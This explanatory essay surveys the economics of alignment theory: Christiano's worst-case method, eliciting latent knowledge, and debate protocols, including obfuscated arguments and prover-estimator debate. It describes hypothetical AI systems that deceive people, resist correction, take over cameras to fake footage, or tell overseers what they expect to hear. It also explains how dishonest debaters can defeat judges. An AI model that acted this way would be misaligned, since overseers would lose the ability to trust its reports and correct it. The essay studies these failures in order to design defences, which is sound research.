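Christiano described this way of working in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of a training method, then tries to come up with a plausible story in which it produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the method if he finds a single such story, even if the failure is unlikely, because he wants a method that works in the worst case. He then revises the method or looks for a new one.

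One method he rejected resembles RLHF. A system predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses the plan it expects them to rate highest. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than its raters and finds a plan to quietly take control of the cameras and make them show fake footage, which can look better than anything that could really happen.

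Christiano also checks whether the stories are consistent. He once rejected a method because a system might learn to simulate the world in terms of atoms. That story was inconsistent, since a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But the method failed in the same way in a more realistic story, where the system thinks in concepts unfamiliar to people, so he went back to revising it.

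*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), applies the procedure to an AI system that knows more than its cameras show. In the report's example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might know about the theft from its model of the world, while a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

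An obvious proposal is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the correct answers in cases they can check. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to say what a person would believe after watching the video. It gives the same answers as an honest reporter whenever people judge the case correctly, and differs only when they are fooled.

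More labels of the same kind would not help, because both reporters would get a perfect score on them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even with error-free labels, training does not favor the truth over what the questioner believes. If the labels contain mistakes, the reporter that repeats people's beliefs fits them better. A team could have spent a great deal on labels and wrongly believed it had succeeded, whereas finding the counterexample took only some thought.

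Christiano gives three reasons why aiming for the worst case might be easier than studying real systems:

- It is often quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.
- Researchers can use simple or extreme cases, which are easier to reason about.
- A method that survives many different failure stories has a good chance of working on future systems, even if nobody knows what they will look like.

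The price of human feedback is not on this list, although he had called it a serious obstacle in "Efficient feedback". He mentions collecting data only as part of the work that would follow a theoretical success. So ARC's approach is not mainly a way to save money on raters, though it does avoid paying them during the search.

The savings may also be temporary. Christiano expected practical work to cost orders of magnitude more than theory even if the theory succeeded. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. He therefore wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel.

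The standard of proof is vague too. Nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world, as a computer scientist can specify every point and line in a difficult network, so researchers may disagree about whether a story is plausible enough to rule out a method. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges that it may overlook methods that depend on the structure of real machine learning models. An experiment might reveal that structure, but a search for worst cases gives researchers little reason to look for it.

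### Counting the judgements in a debate

The theory of debate has exact definitions, and some of its results put a limit on the human labour needed. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers a question in a single step. They count the questions and ignore how the person arrives at the answers.

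Both debaters can predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so only those questions cost money. How much computation the honest debater needs also matters. In the original 2018 theory, an honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps to win. In the new version, if the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T × log T steps to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

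In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of the work. The other points to one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that step. There is a real mistake to point to if and only if the work is wrong.

As an illustration, suppose a model drafts a contract with 1,000 passages, and an expert who charges $110 an hour needs two minutes to check each one. Reading the whole contract would take 33 hours and cost about $3,700 for a single training label. With debate, the expert reads only the disputed passage, which costs about $3.70. A contract ten times as long would cost about $37,000 to read in full, but the debate would still cost about $3.70. This saving requires that the expert can judge a passage without reading the others, and that the model can write out an argument that people could have checked in full.

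Real people do not always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper also covers judges whose answers vary. In its example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of raters depends on K, a measure of how much small changes in the answers affect the final result. If K is 2, changing the probability of each answer by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final result by at most two points. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the task.

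The fixed cost can still be enormous. For K = 1, the published protocol requires the prediction to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the raters' share and uses about 20 million answers to check this. At 67 cents each, settling the dispute about one caffeine study would cost over $13 million. Proofs like this show how a cost grows, and researchers rarely write them to keep the fixed part small. The computer-checked version of the theorem also uses different constants. But even an ordinary poll would need about 260,000 answers for a margin of error that narrow. The result is encouraging for very long tasks, but researchers can't yet use it to set a budget.

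Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Their motive is explicitly economic, since they describe human time as typically one of the most expensive resources. One debater writes down the result of each of m steps in a computation, and the other gives the number of a step that is wrong. The judge reads that number, the result of the step and its two inputs:

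**bits read ≤ log₂ m + 3**

This is 23 bits for a computation of about a million steps and 43 bits for a trillion steps. However, bits measure human effort poorly, because reading a step number takes almost no time, while answering one question about values might take an hour. The paper leaves open how such questions would change the total and whether debates between real language models would be as efficient. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

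### Obfuscated arguments in debates between people

That last assumption had already caused problems in experiments. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates at OpenAI in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. The team looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, then changed the rules to prevent them. They introduced a fixed format because debaters avoided precise answers, and added cross-examination because debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. In cross-examination, the opponent can ask a saved copy of the debater what a statement meant.

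Barnes and Christiano then found a strategy they could not stop, which they call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can build a long argument by adding relevant claims that would each have about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer were wrong. After enough of these, the debater has probably assumed several false things, without knowing which ones, and can use them to defend a false answer. The honest debater knows that there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it.

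They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. One of these claims must be false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, they could find the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers this large.

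A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and one already had about 30 steps with less than half of it worked out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 90% chance, the judge would need to check 922 steps, so debate would save almost no human labour.

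Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the human experiments uncovered this problem. Barnes and Christiano are more cautious. They write that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, and that the new finding was how often a dishonest person could create it in ordinary language. The experiments therefore gave researchers a practical reason to change the theory.

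After this result, Barnes and Christiano wanted to know when people could trust what a model had learned from data. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably suit this question better than more experiments with people. Brown-Cohen and Irving later designed new debate protocols to deal with obfuscation. The 2023 protocol avoids it by making the debater write out the full argument, which gives up much of the efficiency of exploring only one branch.

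### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the branches but no longer require the opponent to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
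4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains more when Bob's estimate is further from the truth, but she loses if she gets the direction wrong. In the early rounds, the protocol checks Bob's estimates against his own later ones. It uses human judgement only in the last round.

Suppose that Alice obfuscates by splitting a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 25% chance of being false, which lets him reject the whole argument without finding the error. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, which Bob rated 75% likely to be true, so his estimate is off by 25 points. If she splits that subclaim into four in the same way, he will probably be off by about six points, and by the fifth level by only 0.1. Those five levels would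 contain the 1,024 steps of the earlier example, but Alice would gain almost nothing by hiding a mistake among them.

An honest Alice can win only under two conditions. She must know the answers to the subquestions that arise, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. The paper measures this with a number, ρ (rho):

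**chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong**

For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. Overturning her claim would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies. If a random quarter of them were wrong, each would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4. Arguments that combine plenty of independent evidence can be stable, much more so than a long proof that fails if any one step fails.

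Without a stable argument, the protocol may reject a true answer, but a dishonest Alice cannot expect to gain. The researchers chose this because they would rather lose some useful answers than accept false ones. Stability also affects how much computing Bob needs. With five levels, raising ρ from 2 to 4 multiplies the paper's bound on this by about 4,000. The bound also contains a factor that is about 4,000 when Alice makes four subclaims at a time and about a billion when she makes ten, so she has to split arguments into very few parts.

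The first version of the main theorem contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The correction required no new labels, but other researchers could have cited the faulty theorem for up to a year before it was fixed. Irving said in the 2026 interview that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments in general.

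### What the proofs assume about people

Irving's strongest argument for theory is that it can address systems that do not exist yet. He told 80,000 Hours that current models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, while people can debate for hours. Experiments with these models therefore cannot show how a long debate between much stronger systems would go, however many judges researchers hire. A mathematical model can describe such a debate, and a proof about it covers every strategy the model's assumptions allow, including ones no current system has tried.

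But the judge in these proofs is also a mathematical object, while human judges make mistakes. Suppose experts consistently misjudge ten of the 1,000 passages in the contract. They are right 99% of the time, which would be excellent in most labelling projects. In the simplest protocol, however, a dishonest opponent that can predict their mistakes can always dispute one of those ten passages and win. Asking about only one step saves money, but it makes the result depend on the worst judgement rather than the average one.

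Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed this as an open problem in 2023. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers a weaker assumption in a discussion of its research agenda, namely that people err on a small, unknown share of questions. A protocol could then try to detect when errors on that share would be enough to change the answer, and report uncertainty in those cases.

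In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) make a similar assumption for a system with only one AI. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. In their version, the model proves to the judge that it did the work correctly, and the judge spot-checks the human answers the model relied on. This works if changing a small share of those answers would not change the result. For example, if a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, a random check of 300 has at least a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer.

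They argue that most conclusions based on human judgement should be this robust anyway, and suggest making them so by asking several people or rewording the question. This helps with careless mistakes, but much less with errors that people share, such as when Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence. No proof can establish how common such errors are, so researchers have to ask people to find out.

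### Proofs and human studies at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's alignment team divides its research between theory and experiments. It uses and funds theory to obtain "asymptotic guarantees" that, under stated assumptions, a training method will become safe enough given sufficient training and data. It uses experiments to test whether the theory applies to real models and to cover gaps such as the quality of human input. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from the team, describes splitting a broad claim about safety into smaller problems that different groups can work on at the same time.

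The institute leaves several of the questions raised by debate theory to human studies, which it lists in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a part of its research agenda:

| What the theory needs | What researchers would test with people |
|---|---|
| Small changes do not overturn the result | Whether slightly different inputs change the outcome |
| Judges have no serious shared bias | Whether discussion, more time or weighting answers by confidence reduces systematic errors |
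| An honest prover can make a stable argument | How well prover-estimator debate works with human participants |
| A debater can be questioned in isolation about an earlier statement | Whether cross-examination helps when researchers cannot save a copy of a person's mind |

When the institute wrote the agenda, nobody had tested prover-estimator debate empirically. The agenda proposes using people as debaters where language models are not yet capable enough. In 2019, Irving and Askell had given the same reason for using people. The agenda also recommends running small trials first, because the OpenAI experiments had revealed flaws in the rules that the original theory had not.

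Theory can make these studies cheaper by narrowing what they need to test. A team that knows stability is essential can change one input at a time and look for large effects, instead of running hundreds of complete debates to see which side wins. The human results can also show that theorists need to revise a protocol. If small changes in wording changed people's verdicts unpredictably, a better proof about stable arguments would have little practical use.

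### Whether AI makes alignment theory cheaper

In 2026 Irving left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that plans to automate much of its research on alignment theory. His co-founders include people from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They argue that a computer or another model can check a proof, so an AI system can try many ideas without waiting for people to score each one. Anthropic's agents could also work this way on the weak-to-strong problem, but only because people had already labelled the test data.

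The founders' main evidence is progress in mathematics, including an AI system's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026. Their statement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" is a slogan, and neither their launch announcement nor their later funding announcement compares the cost of producing an alignment theorem with and without AI help.

Theoretical research on a large scale is expensive. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed $108 million would buy about 160 million preference comparisons at 67 cents each, though the grant pays for experiments as well as theory.

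Resolution's founders also have doubts. They point out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models have worse judgement about this than the best human researchers. For example, a computer check could have shown that the original theorem in the prover-estimator paper did not follow, but someone still had to find a definition of stability that made the theorem true and was realistic for human arguments.

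Producing proofs faster would not lower the cost of testing their assumptions about people. If researchers ran 200 prover-estimator debates and paid two debaters and a judge $20 each for an hour's work on every debate (illustrative figures), the labour would cost $12,000 however long the proof had taken.
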